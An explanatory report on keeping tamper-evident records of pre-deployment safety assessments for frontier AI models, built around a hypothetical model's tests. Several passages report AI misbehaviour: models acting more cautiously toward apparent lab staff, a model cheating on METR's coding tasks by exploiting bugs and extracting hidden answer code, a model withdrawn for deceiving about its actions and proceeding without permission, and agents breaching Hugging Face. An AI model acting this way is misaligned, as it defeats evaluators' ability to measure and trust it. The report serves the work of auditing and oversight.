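# Record-keeping and audit trails for pre-deployment safety assessments of AI models

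## What a pre-deployment safety assessment is and what records it leaves

In a pre-deployment safety assessment, a developer, the company that trains an AI model, judges before release whether the model's risks are acceptable. The assessment includes tests, analysis of their results and a decision. Outsiders sometimes help, but much of the testing happens inside the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026).

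The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Several laws define them by the computing power used in training, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art.

An assessment leaves behind test plans, logs of thousands of test runs, scores and corrections to them, memos, and a signed release decision. Together these records make up the assessment file. The public sees almost none of the file, but does get a system card, a report in which the developer summarises its tests and safeguards. Anyone who later doubts the card has to check it against the file, which may no longer exist.

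Outside evaluation of AI models became a pressing matter in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability; the heads of leading AI companies then promised to let outsiders evaluate their models, California's governor signed two laws on the organizations and people who do this work, and nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already listed pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders lack information, and had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. But outsiders can verify tests that ended months ago only against the records the developer kept.

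### One assessment from start to finish

Tern-2 and its scores and dates are invented, but the steps are real and come mainly from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the company's procedure in some detail. Twelve companies have published documents of this kind, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and other developers' procedures may differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not specify a holder for most of the records, so the holders named for Tern-2 are plausible guesses.

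The assessment starts before the model is finished. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. No test measures this directly, so the developer picks tests that stand in for it and decides in advance what score will count as a warning, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". For Tern-2, the safety team writes a plan in March that specifies 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, ten attempts at each, and a warning score of 60 percent. The team keeps the plan, along with the version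 of the framework then in force and the analysis of how an attacker might use the model. The plan's date matters as much as its contents, because a warning score of 60 percent would not constrain the developer if the team set it in May, after the model had scored 57.

Next the team chooses what to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and Tern-2's developer tests checkpoint 41 while training continues. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which may mean building a separate variant. The record for Tern-2 therefore has to cover at least three versions: checkpoint 41, its low-refusal variant, and checkpoint 47, which the developer eventually releases. It gives each version's identifier, its settings and how it descends from the others, and the training team probably keeps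 it in its own registry. Somebody also has to judge that 47 is close enough to 41 for the results to carry over, and unless that judgement is written down, only memory links the tested model to the released one. OpenAI applies a similar test to incremental updates, which need a new assessment if their capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly.

The timing of the tests is in dispute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against the older practice of bringing in outsiders shortly before release to test the final checkpoint. By then a developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before a model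 moves to the next. Under that arrangement, one model has several sets of assessment records, and the earliest may date from long before release.

Software then puts each question or task to the model and logs what happens. The log of a single run, called a transcript, contains the inputs, the model's outputs, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and the score. Tern-2's biology test alone produces 2,000 transcripts, which are stored on the evaluation team's servers. Red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards, adds transcripts that are longer and less uniform. Small omissions in a transcript can matter. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models adapted their behaviour to the person they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small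 on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI labs. If a tester identified herself in the opening instructions and the transcript omits them, a reader would not know that her identity may have affected the model's behaviour.

Scoring often requires judgment. Free-form answers about laboratory work have no answer key, so the developer gives them to human experts or, more cheaply, to a second AI model as a grader. On the first pass, the grader accepts 1,140 of Tern-2's 2,000 answers, or 57 percent, just under the warning score. A biologist then checks a batch, notices that the grader has been rejecting good answers because of their format, and has the whole set rescored. Another 120 answers pass, raising the result to 63 percent. The evaluation team now holds the first scores, the corrected scores, the grader's instructions and, ideally, a note of who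 changed what and why.

OpenAI compiles such results, with any observations that bear on how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The score alone does not determine the finding, because OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how the company meets its legal duties, adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Findings can also change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that the company had earlier thought its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity,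 ran more tests, and concluded that it did. A later reader needs both findings, and the evidence behind each, to reconstruct a case like that.

Tern-2's advisory group treats the model as High in biology, so the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, adds a monitor that watches for them, and checks the identity of biologists who need fuller access. The developer then tests these safeguards. OpenAI used to do this by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it called that approach flawed in 2025 and now assesses each safeguard separately. The records therefore differ from those of capability tests. They include, for instance, logs of attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model out of its refusals) and the share of bad requests that the monitor missed. The safeguards team keeps these records and summarizes them in a Safeguards Report, which lists the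 ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, the remaining risk and the limits of the information.

An outside evaluator may now test the model too. An evaluator is a person or body that tests the model itself, and an outside one does not work for the developer. OpenAI treats this step as optional and brings in third parties when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. Outside testing also splits the records, because the evaluator normally has its own notes and results while the developer has the logs of the system the evaluator used to access the model. Sometimes the developer may hold nearly all the records. When researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in the summer of 2026, they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according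 to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Someone then has to approve the release. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It also promises to document the justification for the final acceptance of risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Tern-2, the chief executive signs a two-page memo in July, and the company secretary files it.

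An assessment can lead a developer not to release a model. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's promise to publish results covers major deployments, so a model that is never released may have no system card. In that case, the assessment file is the only full account of why the company withheld the model.

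Tern-2 ships, and its system card appears the same day. OpenAI says it will publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category and the reasoning for the decision, redacting or summarizing where it sees a need to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI also writes a separate Model Report for legal purposes. Tern-2's card has one line on the biology test, which lists a result of 63 percent, treated as High.

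### Records and reports

That line is accurate, but it leaves out that the first score was 57, that someone corrected the grader, and that the developer tested a different checkpoint from the one it released. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but they are what a sceptic would ask about first.

A record here means something made during the assessment, before anyone knows the outcome. The author of a report writes afterwards, knows the result, and chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets readers tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even a scrupulous author has to leave out most of the material. Reports on the same work also vary in length. CNA reported that after the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary.

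Some documents are both a summary of the tests and a record of what the decision-makers saw. Tern-2's Capabilities Report can mislead readers about the tests because it is a summary, but it is also the best evidence of what the advisory group had in front of it on the day it decided. The same is true of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as a goal and proposes that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

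People can also replay records, which they can't do with a report. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

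Reports are still necessary. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He has a point about volume, since two thousand transcripts are useless to an outsider without a guide to what they contain. But the people who could explain them change jobs.

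### Testing the model and auditing the account

An outsider who doubts the 63 percent figure can act as an evaluator and put her own laboratory questions to Tern-2, which requires access to the model. Or she can act as an auditor, an independent party that checks a developer's claims, controls and records against a stated standard. She then needs the file to rescore a sample of the 2,000 transcripts, check that the plan really dates from March, and look for test runs missing from the Capabilities Report. She will also produce her own file, called workpapers, which records what she examined, what she found and how she reached her conclusion.

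Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their definitions, evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and an audit can involve both and rests on a systematic examination of evidence. Others use the terms more loosely, and real engagements mix evaluation and auditing. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside "assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, which is close to auditing. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, which is closer to evaluation, though METR will work partly from stored test runs and monitoring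 records. Krywko notes that there is not yet an agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so "against a stated standard" describes an aim more than current practice.

Outsiders who can test a model themselves still need the developer's records. By the time a dispute arises, the developer may have updated Tern-2 several times or withdrawn it. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, according to Apollo Research. Testing Tern-2 can't show whether the advisory group saw the corrected score before it voted. Other claims are about what the developer did. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes, CNA reported. Checking such a claim takes a record of the change as well as a retest.

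### The four questions

Any rule on record-keeping for these assessments has to specify what records the developer keeps, how the developer shows that they are intact, how long it keeps them, and who may see them.

The first is hard because much of the reasoning never enters a formal document. The biologist who caught the grading error probably raised it in a chat message. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, a critic of OpenAI's new programme, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. A rule has to settle whether such messages, abandoned test runs and drafts belong in the file.

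A developer has to be able to prove the integrity of its records. Tern-2's developer can state that the test plan dates from March, but a file's date is easy to change. An audit trail helps because it is a time-ordered record of who created, changed, approved or read each item, from which someone else can reconstruct events. It has to cover corrected scores too, since the final table looks the same whether a score was corrected honestly or to suit the developer.

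A retention period is the time for which a developer must keep a record, counted from a stated event. The choice of event affects when each record can be deleted. If the period were three years from a record's creation, the developer could delete Tern-2's March plan four months before its July release memo, although neither makes much sense without the other. Counting three years from the model's release would keep both records until the same date. A legal hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to an investigation or lawsuit, overrides either period. California's suit against OpenAI, mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is the kind of event that leads a company's lawyers to issue a legal hold.

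Who should have access depends on the record, and could include the developer's own staff, outside evaluators, auditors, regulators and the public. The transcripts of Tern-2's biology test contain working advice on dangerous laboratory techniques. The developer has good reason to keep them from almost everyone, but it could publish the date on which it set the bar at 60 percent without endangering anyone.

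## What an assessment file should contain

An assessment file is good enough if someone who knows how to run AI evaluations, but has never worked for the developer, can use it to repeat the test and follow the reasoning from the result to the decision to release. For example, someone may have to check Tern-2's biology result two years after release, when everyone who worked on it has left. Company auditors write their workpapers for a similar reader, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for reproducible evaluations.

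According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a model's answers vary between runs even when the tester sets its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A second run of Tern-2's test might give 62 percent instead of 63, a difference too small to mean much. The stranger also needs the model itself. If the developer has deleted checkpoint 41, she can rescore the stored answers but can't collect new ones. Nobody can exactly repeat some of the work, such as red-teaming by people who have since moved on, so for that work she will have only the transcripts.

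Published guidance covers parts of the file. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a developer's public report should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, based its July guidance on that draft. All three sets of guidance concentrate on automated benchmark tests and cover red-teaming and the testing of safeguards in much less detail, so developers have to decide for themselves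 what most of the records for that work should contain.

### The model and the plan

The file has to identify all three versions of Tern-2: checkpoint 41, its low-refusal variant and the released checkpoint 47. It should also include the settings used to run them, because the same model can perform differently depending on how a provider runs it. The International Network mentions context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save computing).

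Later readers will need to know whether the results apply to the released model. If a developer tested only earlier versions, McCaslin and colleagues want it to estimate the difference in capability, either by running both versions on a benchmark that can still show a difference between them or by describing the training that came in between. They accept a brief description in words, which seems lenient for a model that scored three points over a warning line. Tern-2's developer could also run 50 of the 200 questions on checkpoint 47. That checkpoint would refuse many of them, so it would also need a low-refusal variant.

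Training a model to stop refusing may also slightly reduce its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the safeguarded version scored higher than the version without safeguards on two chemical and biological tests. If the file has scores for both checkpoint 41 and its low-refusal variant, a reader can see whether this happened to Tern-2.

The test plan helps show that the developer didn't choose its warning score after seeing the result, but an outside reader would still want to know what a warning score of 60 percent means. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on a troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability in question, because science undergraduates score 60 percent and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability,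 so more tests are needed. Tern-2's 60 percent might work the same way, but readers can't tell unless the team recorded what the score means.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand with a credible third party. The International Network treats such preregistration as best practice. In its quite demanding version, testers document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Plans can change for good reasons, so the file should hold the old plan, the new one and a dated explanation of the change. The next section covers how to prove the dates.

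### Tasks, settings and transcripts

A benchmark's name and a score can mislead a later reader if the file doesn't record which version of the test was used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every right answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not departed from it.

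The file needs the questions, the answer format, the scoring rules and a version number for each. It also needs the code that ran the test. The International Network recommends recording the commit hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact state of the code.

Prompts, tools and computing budgets matter about as much. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions. It scores 52.6 percent with additional scaffolding (software around a model that, for instance, lets it use tools and work in steps), and 63.7 percent when the testers also raise its computing limits and take the best of five answers. The file has to include the prompts, tools, scaffolding, sampling settings and limits on time or tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write). Critics need these details to judge whether the developer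 tried hard enough to find out what its model could do.

Testers usually adjust prompts until the model does well. If they report results on the same questions they used for tuning, the score comes out too high because the prompts are fitted to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests trying things out on two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and reporting on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. For Tern-2, that would leave only 40 to 60 questions for the reported result, and the Network concedes that absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Whatever the split, the file should show which questions the team used for each purpose, which settings it tried and dropped, and why.

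Existing software captures much of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of each evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, a reader can go from the overall results down to the message history and scoring decision for a single question. Inspect saves logs in its own format by default, and UK AISI advises reading them through its programming tools. Inspect can also export any log as plain text, which is worth doing for records that may be kept longer than the software lasts.

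One of UK AISI's examples shows why scores can't replace transcripts. A model got a question wrong on one attempt because it had trouble forming a correct function call, the command a model uses to run a tool. In a table of scores, it would look as if the model didn't know the answer.

Few people will read 2,000 transcripts, let alone a million, but AI tools can now search them. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. This somewhat weakens Chiodo's complaint about auditors who have a million documents.

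Software bugs can leave gaps in logs. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes one fix for agents' commands that bypassed transcript recording and another for questions that went missing when someone read the logs back. An assessment file should state which version of the logging software the team used, so that a later reader who finds a gap in a transcript can check whether a bug might explain it before suspecting misconduct.

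### One set of answers, several scores

Tern-2's 63 percent is an average over ten attempts at each of 200 questions. The model could have reached it by answering 90 questions correctly on all ten attempts, another 90 on four of the ten, and the last 20 on none, for 1,260 correct answers out of 2,000. Its score would then be 90 percent if a question counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, and 45 percent if all ten must succeed.

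The score under other rules follows from a short formula. For a question with c right answers in n recorded attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one right answer is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the 90 middling questions, with four right answers in ten, the chance is 40 percent with one attempt, 67 percent with two and 83 percent with three. Over the whole test this gives:

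| Attempts allowed per question | Tern-2's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90% |

The right rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on the threat. Ten answers of which four are correct are very useful to someone who can check each one, perhaps by trying it, but of little use to a novice who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad. The plan should specify the rule in advance, and the file should keep every attempt so that a reader who disagrees can apply another rule.

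A reader also needs the results for each question, not just the overall average, to work out how uncertain the 63 percent is. Tern-2 faced only 200 questions, and its ten attempts at each one tend to have similar results. Allowing for that, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 58 to 68 percent, which includes the warning score. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would narrow the interval to about 61 to 65 percent, entirely above the warning score. NIST's AI 800-3 argues for generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can handle grouped results like these. Using data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, it found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

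The file should record how often the grader rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because both errors affect the score. Tern-2's grader at first rejected 860 answers, of which at least 120, or about 14 percent, were right. The biologist who caught this may not have checked for wrong answers that the grader had accepted. If the repaired grader still accepts 12 percent of wrong answers and rejects 2 percent of right ones, a measured score of 63 percent means a true score of (63 − 12)/(100 − 12 − 2), or about 59 percent, which would put Tern-2 below its warning line. The file should also include the sample the biologist checked and her marks.

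McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify the grading model, describe its instructions and report how well it agreed with human graders. They cite evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably, so the grader's identity matters. The International Network wants testers to keep the grader's logs as well as those of the tested model. A reader who has both sets of logs can check the grading without rerunning anything.

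#### The treatment of cheating

METR (2026) ran into a much larger version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It used over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports. The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

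| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

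Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do honest software work. But an assessor worried about hacking may not want to score it as zero, because finding a hole in a test environment is a skill. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. To recount the results under a different scoring rule, an outside reader needs that wording, the list of flagged attempts and the method used to flag them.

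A reader also needs the evidence behind an assessment's conclusion. METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Those scores supported the finding more than the time horizon did, so they belong in the file as well.

#### Failed and discarded runs

A company has a reason to report its model's highest-scoring run when advertising the model, and its lowest-scoring run when testing for dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular general benchmark, and worry that similar practices could spread to safety testing.

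A team could understate Tern-2's score with little dishonesty. If the test used one attempt per question instead of ten, the score would vary by two or three points from run to run by chance. A team that ran the test five times and kept the lowest result would, on average, report about 60 percent.

The file should list every run, including the ones that crashed. The International Network recommends labelling each log by purpose, for example as debugging, development or final testing. Inspect's logs also record a status, which a guide on SkillsMP lists as "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error". If Tern-2's plan called for one final run and the list shows three, an outside reader can ask why. The file should also record how crashes were scored, because counting crashed attempts as wrong answers makes a model look safer than it is.

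### Safeguards, outsiders and the decision

Because a model's refusals can hide its capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose which safeguards were active in each test, how hard testers tried to get around them, and how much refusals affected the results. These disclosures apply to capability tests. The International Network's guidance excludes tests of the safeguards themselves.

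A useful record of a retest would start with the transcript of the successful attack and the versions of the model and safeguards it worked against. It would then describe the change and show the same attack, plus some variations, run against the new version, since a patch that blocks only one exact wording is of little use. Such records would let someone check OpenAI's claim to have patched the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found.

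For outside evaluators, the file should hold the report as the developer received it, the published version, and the terms of access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions in response. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. There is no particular reason to doubt METR's account, but if the file held both the draft and the published post, a later reader could compare them in minutes to confirm that the conclusions hadn't changed.

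An assessment file should record dissent, which is easy to leave out. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, and to state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. In some past releases, they had only hours or days. Suppose a member of Tern-2's advisory group thought the developer should have retested checkpoint 47, and the others overruled her. Her objection, her evidence and the group's reply would fit on a page. If something later goes wrong that a retest would have caught, people can use that page to check whether the decision-makers had a warning.

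People who expect lawyers to read their words may write less, so recording dissent can reduce candour. A short note that the dissenter approves is probably better for candour than a rule that every chat message must be filed. Some messages do belong in the file. The biologist's message about the grader led to a change in a score, so a reader needs it to understand that change. A workable rule might be to file any message that caused a change to the plan, a score or the decision, and any draft that reached the people deciding.

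The stranger should then be able to trace the argument backwards from the signed release decision. Tern-2's two-page memo needs to identify checkpoint 47 as the model approved for release, specify which versions of the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report the chief executive read, and state how much weight each piece of evidence carried. In their examples, McCaslin and colleagues grade evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor, which is crude but much better than a bare list.

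Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions explicitly and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. OpenAI already promises something similar for its release decisions. If Tern-2's memo justifies the release on the condition that the monitor misses fewer than 2 percent of dangerous requests, anyone with later monitoring data can check whether the justification still holds. They couldn't do so if the memo's only justification were "We consider the remaining risk acceptable."

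### What system cards leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti measured how much of this information companies publish. They checked each chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM criteria. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored the report independently, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

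No report came close to meeting all the applicable criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented benchmarks, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also combined the best practice from all three reports and counted 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met, with only eight fully met.

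The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

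The study is small, and all three authors had helped write STREAM, the standard they applied. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little to compare, so the typical report at the time was probably worse.

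The study examined what developers published, so it can't show what records they kept. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, including example questions, full details of how testers elicited the model's best performance, and which results would have overturned the conclusion. Each company must have had its test questions, and probably had its prompts and settings, at least for a while. But it may never have written down which results would have overturned its conclusion.

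### What to keep and what to publish

A developer can keep a complete file and publish only part of it. Test questions lose their value once they are public, since later models may train on them, and working jailbreaks could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if its report confirms that it has shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation. They also suggest publishing an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

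Governments have begun to write separate guidance on the public part of the file. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out disclosure principles that apply beyond automated tests. In July, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted templates for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

For Tern-2, a reasonable division might look like this:

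| Record | Public version | Kept in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Which version the developer tested and how it differs from the released one | The checkpoints, their training history and settings |
| Test plan | Warning scores, their meaning and the date | The full plan and every revision |
| Tasks and settings | Format, number of questions, tools, limits, one redacted example | All questions, prompts and code |
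| Transcripts | Harmless excerpts | All of them |
| Scores | Averages, intervals, number of attempts, the rule on cheating | Results for each attempt |
| Grader | Which model, and its error rates | Instructions, logs and the experts' marks |
| Failed and discarded runs | How many, and why | Their logs |
| Safeguards | What was active, how often it failed | Successful attacks and retests |
| Outside evaluations | The evaluator's report and terms of access | Confidential findings and requested changes |
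| Dissent | The subject of any serious disagreement | The signed notes and replies |
| Release decision | Reasons and conditions | The signed memo and the papers behind it |

The International Network admits that it doesn't know which of these items an evaluator short of resources should put first. A sensible order would start with whatever nobody can recreate, such as a record made before the test of which results the developer would count as a warning. Averages are less urgent because the developer can recalculate them from the raw scores, and it can even rerun the test if it has the old checkpoint.

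## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

Tern-2's developer keeps most of the assessment file on its own servers. Its staff could change a score or backdate the test plan, and someone reading the file two years later might not notice. Cryptography can make such changes detectable at almost no cost. It is harder to show that a record was true when someone made it, or that no record is missing.

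### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Tern-2's team records a transcript's hash on the day of the test, anyone with the stored transcript can later recompute the hash and check that it matches.

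A plain list of hashes is easy to defeat, because someone who alters a transcript can also replace its hash in the list. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version that stores one event per line in a text file. Each line includes a timestamp, the previous line's hash and its own hash. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone changes entry 700 of Tern-2's log, the check fails at entry 700, or at 701 if they also recompute entry 700's hash.

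Someone who can write to the whole log can alter entry 700 and quickly recompute every hash from there onwards, and the hash chain will then pass verification. They can also delete the last 50 entries, since a shorter chain is still valid. An outsider can detect either change only if they hold a hash from the original chain that covers the affected entries.

### A tree of eight transcripts

Checking a single transcript in a hash chain is inconvenient, because the checker has to follow the chain from that entry to a hash she trusts. A Merkle tree shortens this check. To build one, the record-keeper hashes each transcript, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left.

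Real hashes are too long to work by hand. Suppose instead that every hash is a number from 0 to 99, and that the hash of a pair is three times the left number plus seven times the right, keeping only the last two digits. If the first two transcripts have hashes 18 and 47, their pair gives 3 × 18 + 7 × 47 = 383, or 83. Eight transcripts might give this tree:

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
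|---|---|
| Transcripts 1 to 8 | 18, 47, 05, 92, 36, 61, 74, 29 |
| Pairs | 83, 59, 35, 25 |
| Groups of four | 62, 80 |
| Root | 46 |

An outsider who holds only the root, 46, wants to check transcript 6. The developer gives her the transcript and three hashes: 36 (transcript 5), 25 (transcripts 7 and 8) and 62 (the first four). She hashes the transcript herself, gets 61, and works upwards:

- 3 × 36 + 7 × 61 = 535, so the pair's hash is 35.
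- 3 × 35 + 7 × 25 = 280, so the hash of the right-hand four is 80.
- 3 × 62 + 7 × 80 = 746, so the root is 46, which matches.

If someone had altered the transcript so that its hash was 68, the same steps would have given 84, 27 and finally 75. She never sees the other seven transcripts, which is useful when they contain dangerous laboratory advice. The toy function is unsuitable for real use because a forger could easily change two transcripts so that the effects cancel out, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

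Doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to the proof. Tern-2's 2,000 transcripts need 11 hashes, and a million would need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take 640 bytes. Building the tree is also fast. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports more than 1,750 events a second on a similar structure. At that rate, Tern-2's whole biology test would take just over a second.

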